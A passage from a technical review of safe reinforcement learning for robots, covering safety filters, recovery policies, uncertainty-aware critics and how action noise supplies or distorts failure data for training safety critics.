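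The recovery policy can also have gaps. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) first trains a safety policy in simulation, where it can start from any state, then freezes it and uses it to protect a second policy that is learning to reach goals. In a version of Cart-Pole, the safety policy takes over when its critics estimate that returning to a balanced state would take more than 70 steps, and hands control back when the estimate falls below 30.

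Every mistake in Cart-Pole happened while the safety policy was in control. The filter had detected the danger but switched to the safety policy too late. In a typical case, the critics' estimates differed widely just before the failure, which suggested to Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues that the safety policy had rarely trained on those states. Results also depended heavily on the pretraining. One safety policy made no mistakes in three runs, while the worst made more than 25.

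The team could eliminate the mistakes by switching at 30 steps in both directions, but the agent then reached far fewer of its goals. They suggest including the critics' disagreement in the switching rule and letting the safety policy keep learning during exploration. The policy could then correct a gap after the first mistake, which a frozen policy can repeat indefinitely.

### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

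A filter can use such disagreement to stay away from anything it doesn't know. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, train several networks to predict what follows each action. Where the records are plentiful, the networks should agree. Where there are few, their predictions diverge, and the size of the divergence is the uncertainty u. The safety margin then becomes

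min{ g, κ · (ε − u) }

where g is the ordinary margin, κ is a positive scaling factor and ε is the highest uncertainty that still counts as familiar. The margin turns negative if the robot has failed or if the uncertainty exceeds ε. The critic and the recovery policy train on this margin, so they learn to avoid unfamiliar situations in the same way as known failures.

In a simple driving simulation, this caution made up for the lack of failure data. The records contained 1,000 safe drives and none that entered the forbidden zone, yet the filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. It could find the boundary of the zone because the data also ended there. The result depended heavily on ε. When Seo and colleagues set it 0.3 too high, the filter recognised only 43% of the unsafe states.

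They also tested the filter on a harder task, in which a simulated arm must pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table shows results from 1,000 starting positions.

| What the filter avoided | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
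| Unfamiliar situations, after training on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Both | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Both, with a measure that also counts random variation as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Avoiding unfamiliar situations worked about as well as avoiding known failures, and doing both worked better than either. So in this task the failure records contained information that the controller couldn't get by avoiding unfamiliar situations. Two other methods, which lower the scores of untried actions without measuring uncertainty, failed in 33% and 41% of trials. Seo and colleagues conclude that being conservative in this way can't replace identifying failures.

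The drawback of the combined filter shows in the unfinished trials and the replaced actions. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) objects that the method can keep a machine out of unseen regions that are safe. *When World Models Lie* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that uncertainty signals can miss dangerous prediction errors because several networks can agree and all be wrong. Both papers instead adjust the filter's caution according to how far off recent predictions were. This helps with errors the robot has encountered, but it measures them only on actions the filter allowed.

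The filter in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) avoids failures and regions where its model of the machine's motion is uncertain. As safely collected data improve the model, those regions shrink and the filter becomes less restrictive. On a goal-reaching Cart-Pole task and a simulated walker, it reduced failures by two orders of magnitude compared with established safe-learning methods.

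This is the best evidence here that a robot can expand its safe region with few failures. It probably works because motion near a known state is predictable. A model that has learned how a pole tilts at small angles can estimate what happens at slightly larger ones, and the designer has already defined the angle that counts as a failure. A block tower can fall with less warning, and most of the ways it can fall may be missing from the records. A robot can do without failure data for states it never needs to enter, as long as it is cautious enough to avoid them. If the task requires entering an unfamiliar state, the robot needs either a model that predicts correctly beyond its data or examples of what goes wrong there. Seo and colleagues call for safe exploration or active learning to extend the model.

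### Filters computed from a known model

An engineer who has a good model of the machine can calculate the filter instead of training it. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) did this for a small quadrotor drone in *Safety Filtering While Training*. At each step, their filter simulates the next 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, using the drone's equations of motion and a bound on their error. It accepts a proposal if the drone can still reach a state from which a simple controller can keep it safe. Otherwise, it applies the smallest correction that makes this possible.

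The task policy learned to fly a figure of eight in simulation, within limits on position, speed and tilt. The limits were slightly tighter than the figure itself, so following the path exactly would break them. With the filter on during training, the drone exceeded a limit in 0.22% of steps. Without the filter, it exceeded one in 82.8% of steps, or 67.0% with the most effective penalty for violations. The policies trained with the filter finished training flying at least as well as those trained without it, and none exceeded a limit in the final tests as long as the filter stayed on.

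A filter that doesn't learn from failures loses nothing when they disappear from the data. But the task policy may not learn to stay within the limits on its own. One policy scored 214 out of 250 with the filter and only 31 without it, and every policy broke the limits when the filter was off.

The filter also gave the task policy a substitute for the missing outcomes of blocked actions. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reduced the reward in proportion to the size of each correction:

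r − α · ‖proposed action − applied action‖²

A large correction penalizes the policy for proposing an action that was far from safe, even though the drone never carried it out. This works because the calculation is reliable. With a learned critic, the same penalty would also discourage harmless actions that the critic wrongly blocks. The task policy would then stop proposing them, which would make the critic's error even harder to detect.

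The method depends on an accurate model. The team also trained policies in a more realistic simulation, where violations fell during training from 47.7% of steps to as little as 2.7%, and then flew them on a real drone. The largest model errors were outliers, so the team set the error limit at the average plus three standard deviations, which left some errors outside it. They had estimated the model from flights without the filter.

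## Action noise as a source of failure examples

Action noise is a random change to a machine's actions while it collects data. It makes the machine act less precisely, so it can supply failures that a good task policy and a working filter no longer produce. The noise level, σ (sigma), is the size of the change, usually its standard deviation.

Many learning algorithms already use action noise to find better ways of doing a task. Training a safety critic requires noise to produce examples of failure, and the kind of noise that works best for one purpose may not suit the other.

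### Kinds of noise

The kinds differ mainly in how long each disturbance lasts, which largely determines the failures they produce.

The briefest kind of action noise is an *occasional random action*. With a small probability, the program ignores its policy for one step and picks an action at random. Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022) note in *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* that programs choosing from a list of actions often start with a high probability and lower it during training. This noise produces failures that a single wrong move can cause, such as a step off a ledge. On the Go2, which acts 50 times a second, a random action lasts 0.02 seconds, and the policy will usually correct it before the robot falls.

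*Gaussian noise* changes every action a little:

a = μ(s) + σ · ε

Here μ(s) is the policy's own action, and ε is now a random number instead of a risk threshold. The program draws a new ε at each step from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When actions range from −1 to 1, a common σ is 0.1. The machine then strays only slightly from its usual path, so it fails mostly where that path already runs close to a limit.

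*Correlated noise* also changes every action, but each change resembles the one before, so it pushes the machine the same way for a while. The best-known version is Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, in which the noise n follows the rule

n(t) = (1 − θ · dt) · n(t−1) + σ · √dt · ε

Hollenstein and colleagues took the settings θ = 0.15 and dt = 0.01 from a widely used software library. With these settings, the noise keeps 99.85% of its value from one step to the next, so a push takes about 460 steps to fade by half, or about nine seconds on the Go2. Such long pushes can produce failures that build up slowly, such as drifting off the field.

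*Coloured noise* is a broader family whose power at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^β, so a larger β makes slow variations stronger. White noise (β = 0) has no correlation between steps, pink noise (β = 1) has some, and red noise (β = 2) has a lot.

Some policies are random themselves. The network in SAC, the off-policy algorithm from the parking test, outputs both an average action and a spread for each state:

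a = tanh( μ(s) + σ(s) · ε )

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. *Pink Noise Is All You Need* points out that this action noise is effectively white noise, which doesn't explore enough in many tasks. Another drawback for collecting failures is that the network can learn a small σ(s) wherever a mistake would reduce its reward. SAC holds its average randomness near a fixed target, but it could meet that target by acting randomly in harmless states and precisely in dangerous ones.

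*Parameter noise* lasts longest, because the program makes small random changes to the policy network's weights at the start of an episode and keeps them until the end. *Switching Isotropic and Directional Exploration with Parameter Space Noise* (2018) explains that the same state always leads to the same action within that episode. A Go2 with altered weights might turn too late at every corner, which is the kind of mistake a slightly different policy would make. In the experiments in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (2017), this noise outperformed action noise, especially on tasks with very rare rewards, but the experiments compared task performance, not failures. Designers can also fit the noise to the errors a learned policy makes.

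### Why independent changes cancel out

Independent pushes go left as often as right, so most cancel. After N pushes of size 1, the typical distance from the start is √N, which is 10 after 100 pushes and 100 after 10,000. If every push went the same way, the distance would be N.

López, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL*, simulated 1,000 random paths of 10,000 steps in a square 2,000 units wide. Paths with white noise stayed near the centre, as the √N rule predicts, because the walls were ten times the typical distance away. Paths with red noise tended to get stuck at the edges. Values of β between 0.5 and 1 gave a balance between staying near the centre and getting stuck at the edges. López and colleagues add that white noise would do better in a smaller space and red noise in a larger one.

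Getting stuck at the edge wastes time when a program is learning a task, but it may help a safety critic, because failures often happen there. Hitting the same wall repeatedly adds little, though. The best noise for learning the task can therefore be a poor choice for training the critic. López and colleagues got the worst average scores from red and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise in learning tests on 12 simulated tasks.

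Correlated noise does help when a machine can reach a state only through sustained effort. In Mountain-Car, a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill and has to swing back and forth to build up speed. When Hollenstein and colleagues drove the car with noise alone, Gaussian and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise earned almost the same reward, about −30. When they trained policies with the same two settings, only the policies trained with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise solved the task. If the hilltop were a cliff, the Gaussian data might contain no falls for a critic to learn from.

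### A worked example

A simple model shows how the supply of failures depends on skill. Let x be a robot's distance from the middle of a path, with a failure whenever x goes beyond 1 or −1. At each step, the controller removes a fraction k of the error and the noise adds a new push:

x(t+1) = (1 − k) · x(t) + σ · ε

The number k measures the controller's skill. At k = 0 the controller corrects nothing, and at k = 1 it removes the whole error in one step.

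In the long run, x averages zero, and its variance v, the square of its standard deviation, stops changing. The new push is independent of the old position, so their variances add:

v = (1 − k)² · v + σ²

Solving for v gives

v = σ² / (1 − (1 − k)²) = σ² / (k · (2 − k))

With σ = 0.3 and k = 0.1, v is 0.09 / 0.19 = 0.47, and the standard deviation is 0.69. The limit at 1 is therefore 1 / 0.69 = 1.45 standard deviations from the mean. Since x follows a normal distribution, it is farther than this from the mean, on either side, about 15% of the time.

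With the same noise and k = 0.5, v is 0.09 / 0.75 = 0.12, and the standard deviation drops to 0.35. The limit is now 2.9 standard deviations away, so x is beyond it only 0.4% of the time.

| Skill, k | Noise level, σ | Standard deviation of x | Time beyond the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 15% |

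To get back to 15%, the standard deviation has to return to 0.69. Rearranging the formula gives the noise this requires:

σ = 0.69 · √(k · (2 − k)) = 0.69 · √0.75 ≈ 0.6

Fixed noise therefore yields far fewer failures as the controller improves. Halving the spread of x cuts the time beyond the limit almost fortyfold, because the limit then lies much further out in the tail of the bell curve. A noise level that produces enough failures with an early controller can produce almost none with a later one, unless a feedback rule raises it.

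The restored failures happen more suddenly than the old ones. With k = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, the robot usually drifts past the limit over many steps. With k = 0.5 and σ = 0.6, a typical push covers more than half the distance to the limit, so the critic has fewer steps before each failure to learn from.

Correlated noise can restore failures without larger pushes. Suppose each push still has a size of 0.3 but has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous one. At k = 0.5, this multiplies v by

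(1 + 0.9 · 0.5) / (1 − 0.9 · 0.5) = 2.6

The standard deviation rises to 0.56, and x spends about 7.5% of the time beyond the limit, nearly 20 times as much as with independent pushes. *Pink Noise LQR* proves that, for linear systems under a fixed linear policy, the colour of the noise changes the expected cost but not the expected path. Similarly, x in the example averages zero with either kind of noise, and only its spread differs.

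In the model, the robot continues after a failure, whereas a real episode would usually end there, so the percentages are shares of time and not failure rates per episode. The model also has no safety filter, and a filter can stop the noise from having any effect.

### Where the noise enters

The program can add noise to the task policy's proposal before the filter checks it. A good filter then blocks proposals that the noise made dangerous, along with the policy's own dangerous proposals. If the critic and recovery policy were perfect, this noise would produce no failures. The noise makes proposals more varied, which helps to find dangerous actions that an imperfect critic wrongly scores as safe, but it provides no information about the actions the filter blocks.

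Noise added to the filter's output reaches the motors unfiltered. Suppose the filter softens the Go2's sharp turn to the nearest one that the critic accepts. The noise will sometimes sharpen the turn again, so the robot makes a turn that the filter would have blocked. Small changes are enough because the filter's output is already close to the limit of what the critic accepts. A switching filter instead replaces the turn with a recovery action such as braking, which may be so different that small noise never brings the turn back.

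Adding noise to the recovery policy's actions shows how much error the robot can tolerate when it is already in danger, because that is when this policy takes over. Data collected with this noise could help with the weakness that Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues found in Cart-Pole, where every mistake happened while the safety policy was in control.

*SafeExplorer* (2026) retrained a simulated running robot with Gaussian noise on every action, including those of the recovery policy. Falls averaged 164 over ten runs without noise, 182 at σ = 0.05, 388 at σ = 0.10, and 1,659 at σ = 0.20, where the noise was about as large as the recovery policy's own actions. The runs varied too much to distinguish the first two averages. The test doesn't separate noise on the recovery policy from noise on the task policy, or measure whether the extra falls improved any estimate of risk.

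The safety critic's record must contain the action the machine carried out, wherever the noise is added. If noise is added before the filter, that action is the filter's output. If noise is added after the filter, it is the filter's output plus the noise, clipped to the motors' limits. If noise is added to the recovery policy, it is the recovery action plus the noise.

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal proposition for why the critic should be trained on executed actions. Such a critic estimates the value of the task policy and filter working together, whereas training on proposed actions pairs each proposal with a next state that a different action produced. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends training on executed actions.

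Recording the proposed action instead of the executed one can be dangerous when training a safety critic. If the filter replaces a proposed sharp turn with braking and the Go2 stays upright, recording the proposal would label the turn as safe. After enough such records, the critic would score the turn as safe and the filter would allow it.

The task policy may need a different record of the action. Eisele and colleagues train the model that predicts the machine's motion on the executed action, but they train the task policy on the unfiltered proposal. Like Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, they penalise the policy for each correction, and that penalty only makes sense if it is paired with the proposal that caused it.

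Logging both the intended and the executed commands lets researchers choose later which to use. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026), a system that gathers training data for robots partly from their failures, records the intended commands, the changes to them, the executed commands and the noise seed. The seed is the random generator's starting number, which researchers can use to reproduce the same noise.

### Noise as accepted risk

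An early method let the designer control the level of danger by setting σ. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) starts with a baseline policy that is safe but does its task poorly. The program copies this policy by storing states, each with an action. A new state counts as known if it is close enough to a stored one. In known states, the program takes the stored action plus Gaussian noise scaled by σ. In unknown states, it follows the baseline policy without noise until the machine is back in a known state.

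García and Fernández call σ the *risk parameter*. They recommend starting σ at 0.0000009 and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage is too high. In a simulated parking task, the car never hit anything in 500 trials at σ = 0 or σ = 0.0009, but its parking barely improved. It learned the best policy at σ = 0.09, with 78.8 collisions on average. It collided far more often and earned less reward at σ = 0.9.

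σ measures only the noise the designer adds, but the car's controls already had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so σ = 0.0009 left the total practically unchanged, while σ = 0.09 raised it to about 0.13. When García and Fernández increased the built-in error to 0.3, a policy that had previously avoided collisions hit the wall continually even at σ = 0. So a machine's own imprecision can also produce failures.

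The most successful σ was 0.09 for parking, 0.009 for hovering a simulated helicopter and 0.00009 for balancing a pole. These tasks use different action scales, so a value that works for one is a poor guide to another.

The failure rate also fell in the pole-balancing runs, as the worked example predicts. With σ fixed at 0.00009, García and Fernández counted 126 failures in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the last 8,000, so the rate per trial fell by more than half. As the policy improved, it kept the pole more upright and the cart nearer the centre of the track, so the same noise pushed them to their limits less often.

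This method used noise to improve the task policy, not to train a critic. It learned only from episodes that earned within 5% of the best reward so far, which excluded the failures. Its risk function was a simple distance check, so more failure examples could not have improved it.

A rival method in the same experiments estimated the probability of reaching a failure from each state, much as a safety critic does. In the helicopter task, it needed about 3,000 episodes to learn this, after which crashes became much rarer. In a business simulation where the failure was bankruptcy, bankruptcies were too rare for it to learn the risk.

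### Safety filters trained on noisy data

Recent filters use noise more directly. Eisele and colleagues train their filter on imagined episodes inside a learned model of the machine. Because the filter should work for any task policy and they can't try them all, the proposed actions in each episode come with equal probability from pink noise alone or from the latest task policy plus pink noise. Pure noise can produce almost any action, while the noisy policy mostly produces actions near those the machine will attempt. They also add pink noise to the filter's own decisions, at a new noise level each time.

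Failures in a model do no damage, so the filter can learn from many of them. In the Cart-Pole task itself, Eisele and colleagues recorded at most one failure per run. How much the noise contributed to this result is unclear, because they never trained the filter without it. The method also starts many imagined episodes from states shortly before an earlier failure. Failures increased when the researchers instead started every imagined episode from the task's usual starting states.

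*CrossSafe* (2026), a filter for robots with different bodies, uses both randomness in the policy and unfiltered episodes to vary its training data. Training rewards the recovery policy for random actions, with a weight that falls from 0.2 to 0.02 over the first 20,000 updates. The filter is off in about 20% of data-collection episodes. In these, the task controller acts alone, so its dangerous proposals go through and the buffer records the results. Every version in the experiments used the same settings, so the results don't show what either source of variety contributed.

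*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) warns that a policy that has finished learning to avoid danger would probably supply few unsafe states. The paper compares a safety function trained on data from a reference policy that was sometimes unsafe with one trained on data gathered throughout the careful policy's training. In a simple navigation task, the first led to fewer collisions and more successes. This supports using data from a less careful policy, but that policy's mistakes need not resemble random noise. The test with the bag of sweets, which mixed data from the task policy and the recovery policy, has the same limitation.

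None of these experiments compares the errors of the same safety critic trained with and without action noise. The closest is the block-pulling task of Thananjeyan and colleagues, in which noise made the arm topple blocks and the controller did much worse without pretraining on the resulting data. But the comparison was with no pretraining data at all, so the result doesn't show how well the critic would have learned from the same number of steps without noise.

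## What too much noise does

Action noise can supply the failures a safety critic needs. *Over-exploration* means adding so much noise that it causes damage, distorts what the critic learns or pushes useful records out of the replay buffer. A noise level can cause one of these problems without causing another. For example, a simulated robot can fall thousands of times without being damaged, but its critic can still finish training with wrong scores.

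### Damage to real machines

When a simulated robot falls, the program resets it and continues, but after a real fall a person may have to replace a broken glass, fetch an object from the floor or repair a joint. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) calls such events intervention-requiring failures and attributes them to the randomness that exploration adds to a robot's actions.

FARL prepares a task policy, a recovery policy and a world model before the robot starts practising. At each step, the world model estimates whether the next few steps will include a failure, and a switching filter acts on that estimate. Only the task policy keeps learning during practice. The recovery policy is frozen because there was too little failure data to keep training it.

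In simulation, the researchers collected failures by running the pretrained task policy with random noise and keeping the runs that failed, which gave 20,000 to 200,000 recorded steps per task. The noise produced failures like those that practice was likely to cause. On the real arm, a person guided the arm into failures by remote control, which took 10 to 20 minutes per task.

In four simulated tasks, FARL reduced the number of episodes with a failure by an average of 43.6%, compared with the same kind of training without failure avoidance. Each task still produced between 879 and 3,393 such episodes over a million steps, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with real glassware. On the real arm, over 50 practice episodes in each of three tasks, failures fell by 73.1%. This percentage is based on the number of recorded steps in a failure state, so a failure that lasts several steps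 is counted several times.

Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, studied falls during *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a finished policy to new conditions. They started with a deliberately fragile Go2 policy from one simulator and counted falls, collisions and joint-limit violations, apparently while it adapted to a second simulator. SLowRL freezes the original network and trains a small correction that has less than 1% as many adjustable numbers. The table gives the average number of failures over four runs.

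| What training could change | Safety filter | Failures while trotting | Failures while jumping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole network | Off | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| The whole network | On | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| A small correction (SLowRL) | On | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The counts are approximate because the paper's text doesn't match its table. The text gives 27 jumping failures for the second row instead of 17.5, and it describes SLowRL as free of failures.

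All three methods took random actions to explore, yet their failure counts differed widely. The filter prevented about three quarters of the jumping failures, and limiting the changes to the network prevented most of the rest. Some of the failures therefore probably came from abrupt changes to the policy, which a lower σ would not prevent. The team didn't vary the noise, so we can't tell from the experiment how many failures it caused.

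Collecting failures in simulation avoids physical damage, but Daneshmand and colleagues warn that a safe region learned purely in simulation often doesn't match the real robot, because real ground contact differs from simulated contact. They used a hand-designed safe region instead. A designer could also combine FARL's two sources of failures, using noise to produce many in simulation and then staging a few on the real machine to correct the critic.

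Random inputs are an inefficient way for a real machine to explore. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) considers a filter that sometimes has too little information about the machine to guarantee the safety of even one action. In 100 simulated runs with a car's cruise control and a quadrotor drone, random inputs led to more failures than inputs chosen to provide the missing information.

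### Risk estimates that include the noise

Noise can also make a critic overestimate danger, as a textbook exercise called cliff walking shows. A program has to cross a grid 4 squares high and 12 squares wide, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are cliff. The program loses 1 point for every step and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route runs along the row just above the cliff. To explore, the program picks a random direction 10% of the time.

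The exercise compares two learning algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both adjust the score of each move towards the reward r plus the score of the next move, but they choose that next move differently:

Q-learning: r + max Q(s′, a′), using the best next move

Sarsa: r + Q(s′, a′), using the move the program really makes next

Q-learning ignores the program's future random moves, so it learns the route along the edge, which is best for a program that never moves at random. During training, random moves occasionally make the program fall off. Sarsa includes the random moves in its scores, so it learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid and collects more reward during training. If the random moves gradually stop, both algorithms end up with the shortest route, along the edge.

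The same difference affects a safety critic. On a square above the cliff, the chance of a random move is 0.1, and one of the four directions leads over the edge, so each step carries a risk of 0.025. Ignoring small detours, the risk over ten such squares is

1 − (1 − 0.025)^10 ≈ 0.22

An undiscounted Sarsa-style critic would rate the start of the edge route as 22% risky, compared with 0% for a critic that evaluates the policy without noise. With a 10% threshold, a filter using the noisy estimate would allow the edge route only when four or fewer cliff squares remained.

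The 22% figure is correct while the random moves continue. Once the designer switches them off after training, the figure is wrong and the filter blocks a harmless route. The error can persist because a blocked action leaves no record of what it would have done.

How vulnerable a critic is to noise depends on where its training gets the actions that follow each state. The critic from Ju and colleagues is highly vulnerable because its labels come from how the recorded episodes actually ended. If a random push makes the robot fall, every state in the preceding half-second gets an unsafe label, including states the policy would have handled well without the push.

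For critics that use the recursive equation, noise can do harm only through the next action, a′. Noise in the current action, a, does no harm, because the critic scores each action separately. If training takes a′ from the noisy record, the critic learns as Sarsa does. If training instead computes a′ from the current policy without noise, the critic evaluates the noise-free policy, even though noisy behavior produced the data.

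The critics in Recovery RL and in the work of Srinivasan and colleagues estimate risk under the current policy, so their estimates include any randomness in that policy. If the policy is random by design, like SAC's, the program has to remove the added noise and also use the policy's average action for a′ to keep randomness out of the estimates.

Distance critics that assume the safest possible behavior from the next step on, such as Oh and colleagues' critic, avoid the problem in the same way as Q-learning. But they can err in the opposite direction, because the highest of several uncertain scores tends to be an overestimate. Suppose a robot has ten possible actions, each with a true score of −0.1, meaning that all of them lead to failure. If the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of its ten scores averages about +0.05, so the state wrongly looks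 safe. A common correction is to choose the action with one network and score it with another.

FARL does not use recorded sequences of actions. Its world model learns what single actions do, then predicts what would happen if the task policy chose the next few. When Li and colleagues replaced FARL's critic with the one from Recovery RL, episodes with failures increased by 14% to 92%, depending on the task. The two critics also differ in their networks and in how far ahead they predict, so the noise may explain little of the increase.

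Theory supports training with noise and then removing it. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyses an algorithm that adds noise to the actions or the policy's weights during training and removes it at the end. Under the paper's assumptions, the resulting noise-free policy is the best one that respects the limits. This guarantee covers the task policy but doesn't show that a safety critic's scores are accurate.

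The critic should evaluate the policy without the noise added only to collect data, but with any randomness the machine will have in use. The car that García and Fernández simulated hit the wall even without added noise when its own controls were imprecise enough. A robot whose feet slip 10% of the time should stay away from the cliff edge.

A designer may also want extra caution. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) deliberately trains a critic to overestimate the probability of failure. An extra term in its training raises the risk scores of actions the current policy would choose and lowers those of actions already in the buffer. The designer can set the strength of that term directly, while caution from noise is harder to control because it depends on where random pushes cause failures.

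### Crashes far from the boundary

A critic has to learn the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states, and many crashes give little information about where it is. Suppose a robot rolls towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can slow down by 4 metres per second every second. It needs 2² / (2 · 4) = 0.5 metres to stop, but the critic has to estimate this distance from records. If the robot stopped in time when it braked 0.6 metres from the wall and crashed when it braked at 0.1 metres, those two records show only that the boundary is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.6 metres.

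Now suppose violent noise throws the robot at the wall 100 times, and each time it starts braking at 0.1 metres or less. All 100 crashes fit every possible boundary between 0.1 and 0.6 metres, so the gap stays at half a metre. Testing the midpoint of the gap each time works much better:

| Robot starts braking at | Result | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35 m | Crash | 0.35 to 0.60 m |
| 0.475 m | Crash | 0.475 to 0.60 m |
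| 0.538 m | Stops in time | 0.475 to 0.538 m |
| 0.506 m | Stops in time | 0.475 to 0.506 m |
| 0.491 m | Crash | 0.491 to 0.506 m |

Three crashes and two successful stops narrow the gap to less than two centimetres. A robot with dozens of state variables has no single midpoint to test, but failures and near misses close to the boundary between safe and unsafe states are still the most informative. Obvious crashes help a critic that has not been trained on any failures, but once it has learned that hitting walls is bad, more of these crashes mainly take up space in the buffer.

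Strong noise can also make the records misleading. If it continues while the robot brakes, it may release the brakes at the wrong moment and cause a crash from 0.8 metres. A critic that doesn't account for the noise would then learn that 0.8 metres is too close.

Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, generate data near the boundary. Their filter keeps a racing car within 3 metres of the centre line of an oval track. They find states in which the car just touches the edge of the track while moving parallel to it, then use the car's equations of motion to calculate backwards how it could have got there. The resulting paths only just avoid failure, and sampling training states evenly from all possible ones rarely produces them.

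After 30,000 rounds of training, adding these paths reduced the filter's failure rate from 0.66 to 0.30 with a two-layer network, but only from 0.50 to 0.45 with a three-layer one. The difference also narrowed with longer training. Boundary data may therefore shorten training more than they improve the final filter. The comparison was with evenly spread states, not violent noise, and the method requires the equations of motion.

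In *Where Success Breaks*, Chen, Cao and Shou (2026) look for a similar boundary without calculating it. They work with robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In their view, a useful failure record shows where a recoverable deviation turned into a failure and how much of the task the robot had completed by then. They run the current policy, with some randomness, in 128 simulated workspaces at once. If the robot grasps a block then drops it, training gives partial credit for the grasp and none for the stage that failed.

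On a real arm, one of the two trained models succeeded in 76 of 90 trials, compared with 73 after standard training that used only success or failure. With different lighting, backgrounds and object positions, it succeeded in 65 trials, compared with 61. These differences are too small to be conclusive, and the experiment improved a task policy rather than a safety critic.

A designer can get more informative failures by limiting noise to chosen states. The program could turn the noise on when the critic's score is close to the threshold, keep it on for a few steps, and then let the recovery policy act undisturbed. If the robot still fails, the designer knows that the recovery policy couldn't save it from that state. *λ-Reachability* applied disturbances to its humanoid at the start of each episode, which similarly separates the disturbance from the response.

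*SafeExplorer* limits exploration for the opposite purpose, to prevent failures. Its task policy acts randomly only inside a safe region chosen by the designer. Outside that region, a recovery policy takes over and acts without randomness. Compared with PPO alone, this reduced falls during training by a factor of about 255 for a simulated two-legged runner, 43 for a four-legged one and 21 for a Unitree Go1 robot. These factors exclude the many falls that occurred while the recovery policies were learning. If those falls are all counted against a single training run, the factors drop to 21, 2.0 and 2.8.

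Noise that stays well inside a safe region protects the machine but gives a critic few failures to learn from. A critic learns more from noise near the edge of that region, where the machine is also more likely to fail.

### When training collapses

Enough noise can stop the task policy from learning at all. The noise test in *SafeExplorer* (July 2026) shows this in both the rewards and the falls. The table gives averages over ten runs of the two-legged runner, with standard deviations in brackets.

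| Noise level, σ | Final reward | Falls during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4,609 (1,062) | 164 (211) |
| 0.05 | 4,212 (587) | 182 (267) |
| 0.10 | 2,813 (981) | 388 (329) |
| 0.20 | 1,863 (542) | 1,659 (1,807) |

Performance at σ = 0.05 was about the same as without added noise. At 0.10, the reward was 39% lower than at zero and falls more than doubled. At 0.20, the reward was 60% lower and falls increased tenfold. The task policy explored randomly in every row, so σ measures only the added noise.

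In the same experiments, plain PPO with no recovery policy and no extra noise earned a reward of 3,277 and fell 5,505 times. At σ = 0.20, the runner with a recovery policy still fell less often but earned much less reward.

The test was meant to show how much disturbance the method tolerates. The researchers didn't use the noise to supply failures, and a distance threshold chosen by the designer, not a learned critic, triggered the recovery policy. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about noise as a source of failure examples. They show that noise can ruin task learning, but not whether training on the extra 1,495 falls would have improved a critic.

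The collapse probably happened because noise as large as the recovery policy's own actions kept that policy from reliably bringing the runner back. Results for the four-legged robot in the same paper fit this explanation. Its recovery policy succeeded only 70% to 91% of the time even without extra noise, and the other methods that depended on it kept returning to dangerous states without learning to avoid them. A third robot had about three times as many falls with a poor recovery policy as with none.

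This suggests capping σ well below the size of the recovery policy's actions. *SafeExplorer* recommends measuring how often a recovery policy rescues the robot before using it in training. Repeating that measurement with the noise on would show how much noise the recovery policy can handle.

A cap on σ doesn't limit individual pushes, because a Gaussian draw can be far larger than its standard deviation. About 0.27% of draws exceed three standard deviations. If a Go2 receives independent noise on twelve joints 50 times a second, that is 600 draws a second, so on average more than one push each second would be that large. Clipping each draw at two or three standard deviations prevents these pushes.

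Clipping doesn't stop small pushes from adding up if the noise is correlated, as in the earlier example of a robot following a path. A designer who uses correlated noise also needs to limit how long a push can last or how many failures are allowed.

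## Setting the noise level from the observed failure rate

With a fixed noise level σ, failures become rarer as the controller improves, and starting with a higher level could ruin the early stages of training. The program instead counts failures as it trains, raising σ when there are too few and lowering it when there are too many.

No published method appears to set action noise directly from a safety failure rate, but some adjust noise using other signals. *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* scales its noise to keep the noisy policy at a fixed distance from the noise-free one. *TT-DAC-PS* (2026), which trains a program to execute stock trades, raises the noise by 5% when recent returns are unusually steady and cuts it by 5% when they are unusually variable.

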